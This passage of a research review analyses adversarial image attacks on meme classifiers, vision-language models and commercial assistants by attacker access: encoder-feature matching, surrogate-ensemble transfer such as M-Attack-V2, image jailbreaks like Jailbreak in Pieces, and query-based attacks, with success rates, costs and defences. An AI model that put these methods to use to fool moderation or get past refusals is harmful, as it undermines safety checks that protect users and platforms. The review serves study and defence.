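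An attacker could also have both, which would be stronger than having either alone. They could match features on the real extractor and use their own classifier to check whether a target image is likely to get the label they want. This is realistic for a system that uses a public detector and a public dataset.

### Why public components add risk

Evtimov and colleagues conclude that region-feature classifiers are more at risk in practice because anyone can download the detector needed to attack them. The retrained extractors in the grid-feature classifiers have no public copy, so an attacker needs the training data to do equally well. The success rates of 44% and 45% are too close to show this difference in risk on their own.

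How much this protects a platform depends on whether its training data is private. The Hateful Memes dataset is public, so both kinds of classifier in the study were open to an attack that worked on nearly half of memes. If a company trains on its own moderation records and also retrains the extractor, outsiders have neither the data nor the extractor. They have to rely on unrelated public models, which worked much less well in the study.

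Retraining the extractor makes it harder for an attacker to obtain the right gradients, but only as long as the weights and the training data stay secret. It doesn't make the extractor more robust, as the near-total success of the full-access attack on grid-feature classifiers showed.

### Vision-language models with a public encoder

Many vision-language models use CLIP or another public network as their vision encoder, often unchanged. The situation is the same as with the public object detector, except that many products may use the same encoder.

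The method most similar to the meme attack is Jailbreak in Pieces, from 2023. A jailbreak gets a model to give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the method splits a harmful request into a harmless-sounding instruction, which refers only to "these things", and an image that supplies the missing subject. Using only CLIP, the attacker alters the image until its CLIP vector is close to that of the forbidden subject. Jain and colleagues list success rates of 85–87% for the version with image targets.

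*VEAttack* aims more broadly to make the model wrong about an image whatever the user asks. It changes the pixels so that the image vectors CLIP produces point in directions as different as possible from the original ones. It uses no captions, questions or correct answers. The researchers tested it on LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and on OpenFlamingo-9B, using 500 images per task and pixel changes limited to 2/255 or 4/255. They scored captions with CIDEr and answers by accuracy.

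| Task | No attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| TextVQA answers | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| VQAv2 answers | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

These are average scores over the three models. They can't be compared directly with the 45% on memes, which counts how many verdicts changed.

Attackers with the same access to the same encoder can get very different results, depending on how they design the attack. CLIP produces one vector that summarises the whole image and a separate vector for each small patch, and LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Three attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B had the same access and the same budget of 4/255. Attacking the summary vector reduced the COCO caption score from 115.5 to 25.5. Attacking the patch vectors reduced it to 7.1 when the attack measured the change in them by direction, but only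 to 39.6 when it used ordinary distance.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved on this method in *PA-Attack*. They thought that pushing features away from the original in no particular direction tends to change only a few aspects of the image. To give the attack a direction, they ran 3,000 other images through the encoder, sorted the resulting features into 20 groups and averaged each group. The attack pushes the image's features away from their original values and towards the average least like them. It concentrates on the patches that the encoder weights most heavily, and updates these weights after the first 50 of its 150 steps.

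On LLaVA-1.5-7B, at a budget of 2/255, the new attack reduced scores by an average of 77.1% over five tasks, compared with 65.2% for the older one. Some of the gain may come from running 150 steps instead of 100. In a test at 4/255, the new attack and a plain encoder attack both ran for 150 steps. The new attack reduced the TextVQA score by 86.3%, and the plain encoder attack reduced it by 77.9%. On COCO captions, the difference was under two percentage points.

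### How close this comes to full access

The next table compares the two encoder attacks with two full-access attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, all apparently at a budget of 4/255. The full-access figures come from *VEAttack*. APGD is a refined form of projected gradient descent, and the ensemble attack combines several runs. Mei and colleagues compare their method with full-access attacks only in a chart of how well attacks carry over between tasks, so the row for their method comes from a separate paper. The two papers give identical scores for the older encoder attack, which suggests the test conditions were the same.

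| Attack | Access | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | TextVQA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 |
| APGD | full | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Ensemble | full | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| VEAttack | encoder | 7.1 | 6.3 | 10.1 |
| PA-Attack | encoder | 4.1 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

An attacker with access to only the encoder can degrade captions nearly as much as one with access to the whole model. Both encoder attacks beat APGD, and the newer one is within about two points of the ensemble attack. The gap is clearer on TextVQA, where the ensemble attack left no correct answers. The full-access attacks are also slower. On the full COCO test, *VEAttack* estimates 25.5 hours for APGD and 41.9 for the ensemble attack, against 8.5 hours for the encoder attack.

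APGD has another weakness if the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. It computes its loss from one task, so the resulting image may do little harm in another. Images that APGD made to spoil answers on VQAv2 only reduced the COCO caption score to 58.5, while the encoder attack, which uses the same image for every task, reduced it to 7.1. On VQAv2 itself, though, APGD cut accuracy to 25.3%, compared with 38.4% for the encoder attack.

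Questions are harder to attack through the encoder partly because the language model can answer some of them without the image. Mei and colleagues give the example of asking what colour a zebra is. The model associates zebras with black and white so strongly that it may answer correctly even when the image vectors are badly wrong. In the formula, h barely depends on E(x) for such a question. An attacker with the language model's weights can target the answer directly, which may explain part of the gap on TextVQA.

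These results are all for models from 2023, and the attacks were much weaker on newer ones. Mei and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B with a larger budget of 8/255 and twice as many steps. Accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 73.3% to 57.0% for Qwen3-VL and from 62.5% to 43.4% for InternVL2. Averaged over these results and two other tests, the attack reduced scores by 38.0%. At the same budget, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores by 84.9%, though on different tasks. The newer models differ in their encoders, language models and training, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Still, the near-total collapse of LLaVA's captions is a poor guide to what an attacker with encoder access would achieve against a current model.

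### When the deployed encoder is not the public one

If a developer fine-tunes a public encoder, an outsider no longer holds the exact extractor. How much they lose depends on how far apart the two networks are. Call the public encoder P and the deployed one D, and suppose that their outputs never differ by more than η on any image. Then

‖D(x') − D(y)‖ ≤ ‖P(x') − P(y)‖ + 2η

In the invented example above, the flip was guaranteed when the features were less than 5 units apart. If an attacker gets within 4 units on the public encoder, the flip is still guaranteed when η is 0.4, because the gap is then at most 4.8, but not when η is 1.

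The difficulty is with "any image", because two encoders that agree closely on ordinary photographs can disagree on adversarial ones. *VEAttack* tests the case where the attacker has the public CLIP but LLaVA-1.5-7B runs on FARE or TeCoA, two versions of CLIP adversarially trained to resist attacks. The budget was 8/255, and the scores are for COCO captions.

| Deployed encoder | No attack | Attack on public CLIP | Attack on the deployed encoder |
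|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 115.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 48.6 |

Attack images made using the public CLIP had almost no effect on either retrained version. The TeCoA score is higher under attack than without one, probably because the researchers computed the clean score on all the images and the attack score on 500. An attacker with access to the retrained encoder itself still did serious damage. So in these cases, the protection against the CLIP-based attack came from the difference between the encoders, combined with training designed to defeat such images.

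Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't aim to make an encoder resist adversarial images, so the results on FARE and TeCoA probably overstate how much protection it gives. The encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL differ from the attacker's CLIP in more than fine-tuning, and images made on CLIP reduced those models' caption scores by only 5–6%, even at a budget of 16/255. These results cover an identical encoder and several that are clearly different, but they don't show how quickly the attack weakens in between, for example after a short round of fine-tuning on a company's own photographs. Measuring that would require saving copies of the encoder throughout ordinary fine-tuning and testing the same adversarial images on each.

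Developers sometimes retrain only the later layers. The attacker can then match features at the last unchanged layer and treat everything after it as part of h, as Evtimov and colleagues' attack did with the detector. The match is still exact in principle, but it is harder at earlier layers because they keep more of the picture's detail. In the extreme case, matching at the pixels would mean replacing x with y, which the budget forbids.

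If the developer trained the encoder from scratch and kept it private, an attacker can get feature-extractor access only through a leak or theft. The attacker may still have dataset access if the training data was public. If the developer publishes the encoder but keeps the language model private, the attacker has feature-extractor access, just as they would with CLIP.

Some systems combine two encoders, so that the output is h(E₁(x), E₂(x), t). An attacker who has only E₁ can match its features, but E₂'s features may still be those of the original picture, so the proof that the output must be the same no longer applies. The result then depends on which encoder h relies on. If the attacker has both encoders, the proof applies again, but they have to find a single image that matches the features of both within one budget.

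The category of feature-extractor access no longer applies when the model has no separate encoder. In some designs, pieces of the image and the text enter one network together and influence each other from the first layers, so no public component turns the image into features on its own. An attacker might have some of the network's layers, for example because the developer started from a public model, but the features at those layers could depend on the text as well as the image. If they do, a feature match would hold only for the text the attacker assumed. It is clearer to describe this attacker as having part of the weights than as having the feature extractor.

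### How often researchers assume partial access

Only four of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues catalogued used gray-box access alone. Their definition of gray-box covers both kinds of access in this section, since it includes attackers who know a component such as the vision encoder or the distribution of the training data.

The count is a rough guide to how many researchers have studied feature-extractor access. One of the four is a 2017 study of voice assistants, which hid spoken commands in sound that people can't hear and did not involve images. Jain and colleagues name Jailbreak in Pieces as an example of a gray-box attack in one place and list it as black-box in another, although its attacker computes gradients through CLIP. They are equally inconsistent about a well-known 2023 attack that used CLIP to fool other vision-language models. Some research on encoder access is therefore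 missing from the gray-box count, either because the survey lists it as black-box or because it had not been peer reviewed and the survey excluded it.

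## No access but technical skill

A skilled attacker without access has none of the system's components and can't query it, so they use gradients from public models to make an image that fools those models and hope it also fools the real system. Evtimov and colleagues include this attacker because some designers don't rely on public datasets or components.

Many papers use "black-box" both for this attacker and for attackers who can query the system. They then separate query-based attacks from transfer-based ones, in which the attacker works only on substitute models. The term "no-box" describes this attacker more accurately, but it doesn't specify whether the attacker has any technical skill.

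An attacker without query access still has to submit the finished image, but learns nothing from the system while designing the image. By contrast, someone who uploads ten versions of a meme and keeps the one that stays online has used queries.

### Attacking several public models at once

A model that the attacker uses in place of the real one is a surrogate. With a single surrogate, gradient descent tends to exploit quirks of that network which others may not share. The ensemble attack looks for one image that works on several surrogates at once, by averaging their losses:

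choose x' to minimise (L(f₁(x')) + … + L(fₙ(x'))) / n, subject to |x' − x| ≤ ε

Evtimov and colleagues used five public networks that recognise objects in photographs: ResNet-152, ResNeXt-50, Inception-v3, VGG-16 and DenseNet. The attack works on the network's last feature map. The network's final answer is of little use here because it has labels for objects, such as skunks, but none for hatefulness.

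In the untargeted form, the loss is L = −‖f(x) − f(x')‖, which pushes the features as far as possible from those of the original picture. In the targeted form, it is L = ‖z − f(x')‖, where z is the feature map of a chosen picture, here one of the same hand-made counterparts used in the attack on the object detector. Having these counterparts makes the attacker's task easier, although it isn't access to the system.

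Some simple statistics show when averaging helps. Suppose the gradient on each surrogate is μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the direction that all the surrogates share and ξᵢ is one surrogate's own deviation. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, prove a bound for a closely related case, averaging over K crops of one image instead of K models:

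variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the deviations. If the same formula holds for models, five surrogates with unrelated deviations (ρ = 0) cut the variance to a fifth. With ρ = 0.5, five surrogates cut it only to 60% and twenty only to 52.5%, so adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. Averaging any number of surrogates recovers only μ, which is useless if the target system doesn't respond to that direction.

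### Results on the meme classifiers

The ensemble attack flipped the labels of 12–17% of the memes that the classifiers had originally labelled correctly. Random noise of the same size flipped about 5–8%, so part of the attack's success is probably due to these weak classifiers easily changing their answers when a picture changes at all. Attackers with the training data or the feature extractor flipped 44–45%.

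Evtimov and colleagues give one range of success rates for both forms of the attack, so their result doesn't show whether having a target picture helped. They found about the same rates for grid-feature and region-feature classifiers. This is a little surprising, because one of the five surrogates, ResNet-152, has the same architecture as the extractor in the grid-feature classifiers. Either the shared architecture helped little after retraining, or the other four surrogates diluted its effect.

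This is the most relevant figure in the study for a company with private data and a private extractor. It offers limited reassurance, because it comes from one fairly simple method from 2020, and attackers with no more access have since done far better against other systems.

### Why an attack transfers at all

An image computed to fool one network can also fool another with entirely different weights. The main explanation is that networks trained on similar data for similar purposes learn to map inputs to outputs in similar ways. If two networks rely on the same faint texture to recognise fur, changing that texture misleads both, even though they store the information about it differently.

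Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tested whether attacks transfer between ten small image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. They looked for a single change to the pixels that would make the classifiers mistake 20 images of one class for another class. Changes computed on some of the classifiers worked as well, or nearly as well, on the others.

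Attacks can also transfer from a surrogate to a target because the two models share parts. Jain and colleagues noted that larger models inherit the weaknesses of their encoders. If the surrogate and the target have exactly the same encoder, the attacker has feature-extractor access, whether or not they know it.

A broader hypothesis is that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Gupta and colleagues note that today's large models all learn from some approximation of the whole internet, and that convergence would make attacks transfer more easily. It would also weaken the protection a company gets from keeping its dataset private, because a public encoder trained on web images may already have learned much the same things.

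### From Bard to current commercial models

Commercial assistants are a natural test for this attacker because their developers publish neither the weights nor the training data. Dong and colleagues attacked Google's Bard in 2023. According to Jain and colleagues, Dong's team used surrogate vision encoders to compute images that Bard then described wrongly. Dong's team reported success rates of 22% on Bard and 45% on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images.

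M-Attack, from 2025, has a narrower goal, which is to make the model describe an altered image as if it showed a target picture the attacker has chosen. Earlier attacks of this kind matched the whole altered image to the whole target picture. M-Attack matches small regions instead, so that the change carries recognisable details of the target, and averages over several public encoders. Its success rates passed 90% on models such as GPT-4o.

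Zhao and colleagues found a weakness in this method and built M-Attack-V2 to correct it. Two crops of the same image gave almost unrelated gradients, even when they shared most of their pixels. This happens partly because vision transformers, the usual kind of encoder, cut a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so a small shift changes what every patch contains. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops at each step and aims at a few similar target pictures instead of heavily altered copies of one. Its surrogates are four CLIP encoders with different patch sizes, because attacks transferred worst between encoders that cut the image up differently.

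The table gives success rates as percentages from the October 2026 version of the paper, including a rerun of Dong and colleagues' method. The first three columns of results use 100 pairs of source and target images, and the last two use 1,000. The budget was 16/255.

| Model | 2023 method | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 11 | 40 | 60 | 28 | 53 |
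| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 12 | 40 | 61 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 13 | 24 | 76 | 32 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 17 | 85 | 97 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 26 | 95 | 98 | 87 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 10 | 88 | 95 | 72 | 88 |

All three attackers had the same access, and on Claude Sonnet 5.5 their success rates ranged from 17% to 97%. An attack from 2023 that used a single encoder never got above 5% on any of these models. But using several encoders isn't enough by itself. Another recent attack, which Zhao and colleagues ran on three encoders, stayed at 4% or below, although they had to run it without some images its developers had not released.

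For models tested on 1,000 pairs, those results are the better estimates. With 100 pairs, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the paper's repeated measurements vary by more than that. M-Attack-V2 fooled GPT-6 Luna in 76% of cases in the main comparison and 58% in another test at the same budget. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 60% in one and 68% in the other. M-Attack-V2 still beat M-Attack on every model in the 1,000-pair test, by about 25 points or more on the three GPT-6 models.

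### What counted as success, and what people could see

The source and target pictures came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Each commercial model described the altered image, and GPT-6.1 Sol, itself one of the models under attack, scored how well the description matched the target. A score of 0.3 was enough to count as a success. A stricter measure used human-written keywords for each target picture. GPT-6 Astra's description matched all of them in only 20% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's in 48%. Many of the descriptions counted as successes therefore included only some of the target's content. Other laboratories have also measured much lower rates for the original M-Attack.

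The budget of 16/255 is fairly large. In a separate set of runs, Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 at smaller ones, with these success rates in per cent:

| Budget | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13 | 20 | 19 | 57 | 20 |
| 8/255 | 44 | 51 | 49 | 98 | 69 |
| 16/255 | 68 | 64 | 58 | 100 | 94 |

At 4/255 the attack fails most of the time on every model but Grok. So the change has to be fairly large to carry over, and people might notice it.

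Zhao and colleagues showed people 50 images, half of them altered, and asked which ones were altered. At 16/255, participants spotted 42% of the altered images and wrongly suspected only 2% of the untouched ones. At 8/255, they spotted 27% and wrongly suspected about 7%. Participants knew that some images were altered and were looking for them, so a person scrolling past would probably notice fewer. Even so, "imperceptible" is too strong a word for changes that participants spotted in 42% of the altered images.

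In a second study, participants saw 40 images from four attacks and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 30% of the M-Attack images, compared with 54% for Dong and colleagues' method. All 40 images were altered, so the study ranks the attacks but doesn't show how often people would detect any of them.

When the attack succeeded, the changes to the image tended to contain clearer shapes from the target picture. The altered image may fool so many different models partly because it contains a faint version of the target, which all of them can recognise. A person still sees the original picture because it is much stronger.

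### Whether this was really "no access"

M-Attack-V2 computes its images entirely on public models, but its developers used results from commercial models to make some design choices. They tested sets of surrogate models on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, and kept the set with the most balanced results. They also chose the gradient step size partly because it worked best on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two of the models they then reported on. An attacker with strictly no access to commercial models would have had to make these choices without those results.

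These choices probably had little effect. The success rate on the GPT-6 models stayed between 64% and 79% across the step sizes tested. Anyone can also now learn from the paper which surrogates work well, without querying a model, so published research gives this attacker some of what query access would have given them.

The same attacker could also have done better with more varied surrogates. When Zhao and colleagues added two public models of other kinds, the success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The variance formula predicts such a gain, because the errors of a different kind of model are less correlated with those of the existing surrogates than another CLIP encoder's would be.

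The attack needs little computing power. On one consumer graphics card, a lighter version took about 24 seconds per image, compared with about nine minutes for the 2023 method.

Some newer models are harder to fool than their predecessors, and others are easier. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of images with GPT-4o and 96–100% with GPT-5, depending on how much reasoning the model did. The 52–61% success rate on the GPT-6 models in the larger test is therefore a real improvement in robustness, even allowing for a different judge. On Anthropic's models, the success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. If growing similarity between models were the main influence on transfer, the rates should have risen everywhere. OpenAI may have changed its encoder, its training or the way it processes images before they reach the model, and an outsider can't tell which.

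More reasoning about the image gave little protection. GPT-o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons, sometimes flagged an area as odd but still produced the attacker's intended description in 98% of cases.

Cleaning up the image first can work much better. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to the image and then uses a generative model to remove it. At a mild setting, the attack's success rate fell to 72% on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.5 and 20% on Claude 3.7. At a strong setting it fell to 6–8% on all three, but that setting comes close to redrawing the image, so it could also remove details that an honest user wants the model to see. The attack was not adapted to this defence. Ordinary JPEG compression barely helped.

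### Images meant to break refusals

M-Attack makes a model describe a picture wrongly. Jain and colleagues call this an integrity attack, because the output is factually wrong but breaks none of the model's rules. They classify attempts to obtain forbidden content separately, as safety and jailbreak attacks, for which the evidence on transfer is very different.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran the most thorough test, using more than 40 open-weight models, 18 of which they built. For each attack, they took a set of harmful requests with compliant answers and adjusted an image by gradient descent until the model was likely to give those answers when given the image. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, then rated how harmful and useful the new responses were.

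Each image made with access to a model's weights broke that model's refusals, usually within 500 gradient steps, even for requests that weren't used to make it. The images had almost no effect on other models, regardless of whether those models shared a vision encoder or language model with the original, or whether the language model had received safety training.

Schaeffer and colleagues also made images against an ensemble of eight models. These images broke the refusals of all eight at once, but they too failed on every model outside the ensemble. Fooling all eight took about as many steps as fooling one, and it should have been harder if the search had been forced towards a weakness common to all vision-language models.

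They suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. There are around 10^2,000,000 possible images of 512 by 512 pixels, but only around 10^100 possible strings of the length used in text jailbreaks. With so many images to choose from, gradient descent can find one that works against each of eight unrelated models without exploiting anything they have in common.

Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between nearly identical models. They trained four models with the same encoder, language model and starting connector weights on overlapping data. An image made for one scored about 87.5% on that model and 40–60% on the other three, up from about 15% without the attack. Further training removed most of the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% for an ordinary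 image.

Attacking eight near-copies of the target together produced much stronger transfer and brought the score close to the maximum. This failed only against a model whose developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model. The attack hardly counts as one made without access, because the attacker needs eight near-copies of the target.

Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim such attacks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and they say that optimising the images differently might have changed the findings.

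### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

To explain the failures, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model's input, which all models receive in the same form, from attacks on its representations, the vectors it computes internally. They argue that attacks on inputs can transfer between models, but attacks on representations transfer only if the models happen to arrange their vectors in the same way.

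They prove this for a simple case. One network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. A second network rotates the representation and adjusts its weights to compensate, so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to x therefore changes both outputs identically. But if the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation itself, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q describes the rotation between the two representations.

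With w = (1, 0) and δ = (0.1, 0), the first network's output rises by 0.1. If the second network's representation differs by a quarter turn, Qδ is (0, 0.1) and the second network's output doesn't change. In higher dimensions, a random rotation nearly always ruins the attack. The average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times that on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. For H = 4,096, a common size in language models, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

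Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. Among the ten image classifiers, pixel changes transferred well, but changes to internal vectors mostly didn't. Of the internal changes, those at the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. With language models, they prepended 80 adjustable vectors to the prompt and tuned them to overcome refusals. These worked, though not reliably, on the model they were tuned for, but had almost no effect on other models with vectors of the same length. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model, whose vectors for the same text pointed in almost the same direction.

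Gupta and colleagues apply this to vision-language models by treating text as the input and an image as closer to a disturbance of the internal vectors. In their tests, a string of text that broke the refusals of two vision-language models also worked on some of the 14 others, in up to 100% of cases, but failed completely on others. They conclude that the connector keeps image attacks from transferring, because after this step no two of the models they compared represented the same pictures in a similar way. The attack did transfer when they skipped the connector and directly adjusted the vectors that enter the language model, though an outsider can't do that to a deployed system.

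Schaeffer and colleagues' results support this. When two models have the same unchanged encoder, both connectors receive the same vectors from an altered image, so whatever stops the attack must come after the encoder. The model that resisted attacks developed on eight near-copies of it differed from them in how its connector was trained.

### Whether the explanation fits M-Attack

Gupta and colleagues' claim that images behave like representations, if taken literally, does not fit M-Attack, which fools many models with images alone. They don't discuss the attack, and their theory needs some adjustment to cover it.

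The results may differ because each attack has to fool a different part of the model. M-Attack has to make the vision encoder recognise the picture as something else. The encoder takes pixels as input, and different encoders have learned from similar pictures to recognise similar things. Once the attacked model's encoder recognises the picture as what the attacker chose, the rest of the model describes it that way as usual. The connector doesn't block the attack, because its developers trained it to pass on what a picture shows.

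Schaeffer and colleagues made their jailbreak images by searching for whatever vectors would push one language model, through one connector, into answering. The encoder doesn't have to represent the image as anything in particular. Another model's connector will turn the same image into different vectors, so the effect is lost.

If this is right, transfer depends more on whether the attack works through what the image appears to show than on whether the attack is an image. Jailbreaks that work through the picture's content, such as those that replace the forbidden subject of a request with an image of it, should then also transfer better.

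The two lines of research are hard to compare directly because they used different surrogates, models, budgets and scoring. Their results don't differ simply because commercial models are easier to fool, since the original M-Attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B. But M-Attack's limit on pixel changes and its use of many crops both restrict the search, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that transfer might need some kind of restriction. A decisive test would use the same surrogates and target models for both goals, and apply M-Attack's restrictions to the jailbreak images too.

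### What no access predicts for each goal

Lack of access now only weakly limits an attacker who wants a specific wrong description. Attacks succeed in about half to nearly all attempts, depending on the model, if the attacker can make changes that a careful viewer sometimes notices. An attacker who would accept any wrong description should do at least as well, since every targeted success is also a wrong description.

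Moderation falls somewhere in between. If a platform uses a vision-language model to judge memes, an attacker could try to make the skunk in a hateful meme pass for roses, which is the kind of change M-Attack makes. The 12–17% from 2020 is therefore a poor guide to the risk there. The rates for wrong descriptions don't carry over directly either, because a partly wrong description may still keep enough of the original meaning for the model to recognise the insult.

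The evidence suggests that an attacker without access to the target model will nearly always fail to break its refusals with an optimised image, unless they can optimise it on closely related models. This protects a private model only against optimised images. The same attacker can use text jailbreaks instead, which have transferred from public models to private ones.

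## Queries, permitted changes and unskilled attackers

Full access, feature-extractor access and no access describe only which parts of a system an attacker has. Attackers with the same parts can still differ in whether they can query the system, how much of the input they may change and how much machine learning they know. Each of these differences can change the success rate considerably.

### What the attacker sees after each query

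*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, sorts 164 attacks that work without the target model's weights. It sorts them by whether the attacker can query the model before submitting the final image, what each reply contains, how closely the attacker's own data resembles the model's training data, and how much of that data the attacker has. A reply may contain only the predicted label, the scores of the few most likely labels, or the scores of all labels.

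Scores help an attacker because almost every edit changes them a little. Suppose a classifier gives a meme a hatefulness score of 0.80 and labels anything above 0.50 hateful. The attacker brightens one patch of the image, and the score drops to 0.79. An attacker who sees the score knows to keep the edit, but one who sees only the label gets "hateful" both times and learns almost nothing. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that already gets the label the attacker wants, then move it towards the original image in small steps while checking that the label holds.

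Suya and colleagues report that with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used all the scores succeeded almost every time.

Commercial services often return only the top few scores, but researchers had designed just one of the 164 attacks for that case. Suya and colleagues adapted a stronger attack to use only the top label's score. Their version beat the existing one, but a label-only attack mostly beat theirs. Since extra information can't make an attacker weaker, this shows only that nobody had yet found a good way to use the score.

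A vision-language model that answers in text doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A yes-or-no verdict on a meme gives the attacker as little information as a label does, but a free-form description gives more, because the attacker can compare it with the description they want and keep the edits that bring it closer.

The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on what resources they have. Suya and colleagues compared attacks that could see all the target's scores. One that relied only on those scores needed 2,317 queries on average. Another first tried images made on four surrogate models, queried further only when those failed, and needed 117 on average. Both eventually succeeded on every image. A cap of 1,000 queries per user would be a much bigger obstacle to the first attacker than to the second.

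### One goal under four kinds of access

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) tests attacks with the same goal under several kinds of access. The attacks target encoders that turn images, text and sounds into vectors in one shared space, where a picture of a dog, the word "dog" and the sound of barking are close together. An application can then label a picture by finding the label with the nearest vector. The attacker alters an image so that its vector is close to the vector of a text they chose, and the researchers call the altered image an adversarial illusion.

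The main test paired each photograph with a randomly chosen wrong label and counted how often the altered photograph received that label. Each pixel value could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. ImageBind and AudioCLIP are public encoders, while Amazon's Titan is a commercial one that outsiders can only query.

| What the attacker has | ImageBind | AudioCLIP | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|
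| The encoder's weights | 100% | 100% | – |
| One surrogate of the same design | 100% | 88% | – |
| One surrogate of a different design | 0% | 1% | – |
| Both surrogates | 100% | 90% | 3% |
| Queries only | 98% | 100% | 30% |
| Queries and both surrogates | – | – | 42% |

An attacker with the weights needed much less than the full permitted pixel change. Changing each pixel by at most one brightness level gave success rates of 93% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. Zhang and colleagues call this setting white-box, but the attacker has only the encoder and not the application that uses it, so for a product built on ImageBind this would be feature-extractor access.

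The transfer results look better than they are. ImageBind and AudioCLIP were both built from versions of CLIP, and the surrogates were public versions of CLIP with the same two designs. The AudioCLIP figures also come from a partly trained copy that was still close to CLIP, and the images didn't transfer to the fully trained version. Only 3% of the images transferred to Titan, whose design is secret.

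Querying worked much better than transfer on Titan, and starting the search from images made on the surrogates appeared to help further. Zhang and colleagues say the Titan tests used 50 images, so the gap between 30% and 42% is about six images and could be chance.

The success rates on ImageBind are nearly equal, but the attacker with the weights matched the target much more closely. That attacker brought the image's vector to a similarity of 0.96 with the target text, where 1 is a perfect match. The attacker with queries reached 0.26, which was enough to change the label because ordinary photographs average only 0.29 with their own correct labels. It wasn't enough for a harder task, in which a second model generates a new picture from the vector. None of the query attacker's images made that model produce the target. When the search ran for all 100,000 permitted queries, similarity rose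 to 0.37 and success on this task rose to 38%, compared with 64% for the attacker with the weights.

The attack on Titan was cheap. At Amazon's price of $0.00006 per query, the reported average of 20,919 queries comes to about $1.26 per image. If the 70% of attempts that failed each used the full allowance of 100,000 queries, that average must exclude them, because it would otherwise be above 70,000. Each failure would then have cost $6, and the attacker would have paid about $15 per success.

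Titan also gives attackers unusually detailed feedback because it returns the vector itself. They can measure exactly how much closer each edit brings the image to the target. A moderation system that uses the same encoder but returns only a verdict would reveal far less.

Knowing about a defence mattered as much as access did. Compressing images as JPEGs before encoding them cut the success rate of the attacker who had the model's weights from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When that attacker included a smooth approximation of the compression in the search, success rose again to 88% and 94% respectively. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a heavier defence, which recreates the image several times with a generative model and combines the results. The paper reports near-zero success for illusions on ImageBind. How reassuring such a rate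 is depends on whether the attacker accounted for the defence.

### Information leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put a number on how much each reply helps an attacker. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn some hidden property T of the model, such as whether a given kind of prompt will get past its refusals. Each reply Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T by some average amount, the mutual information I(Z;T), measured in bits. They then relate this to the number of queries N:

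N ≥ log₂(1/p) / I(Z;T)

where p is the chance of failure the attacker will accept. Suppose each reply leaks 0.01 bits and the attacker accepts a 5% chance of failure. The formula gives 4.32 / 0.01, or 432 queries. If the developer starts showing more of the model's output and the leak doubles to 0.02 bits, the number halves to 216. Greater certainty costs the attacker less than one might expect. Cutting the chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400 only doubles the number of queries.

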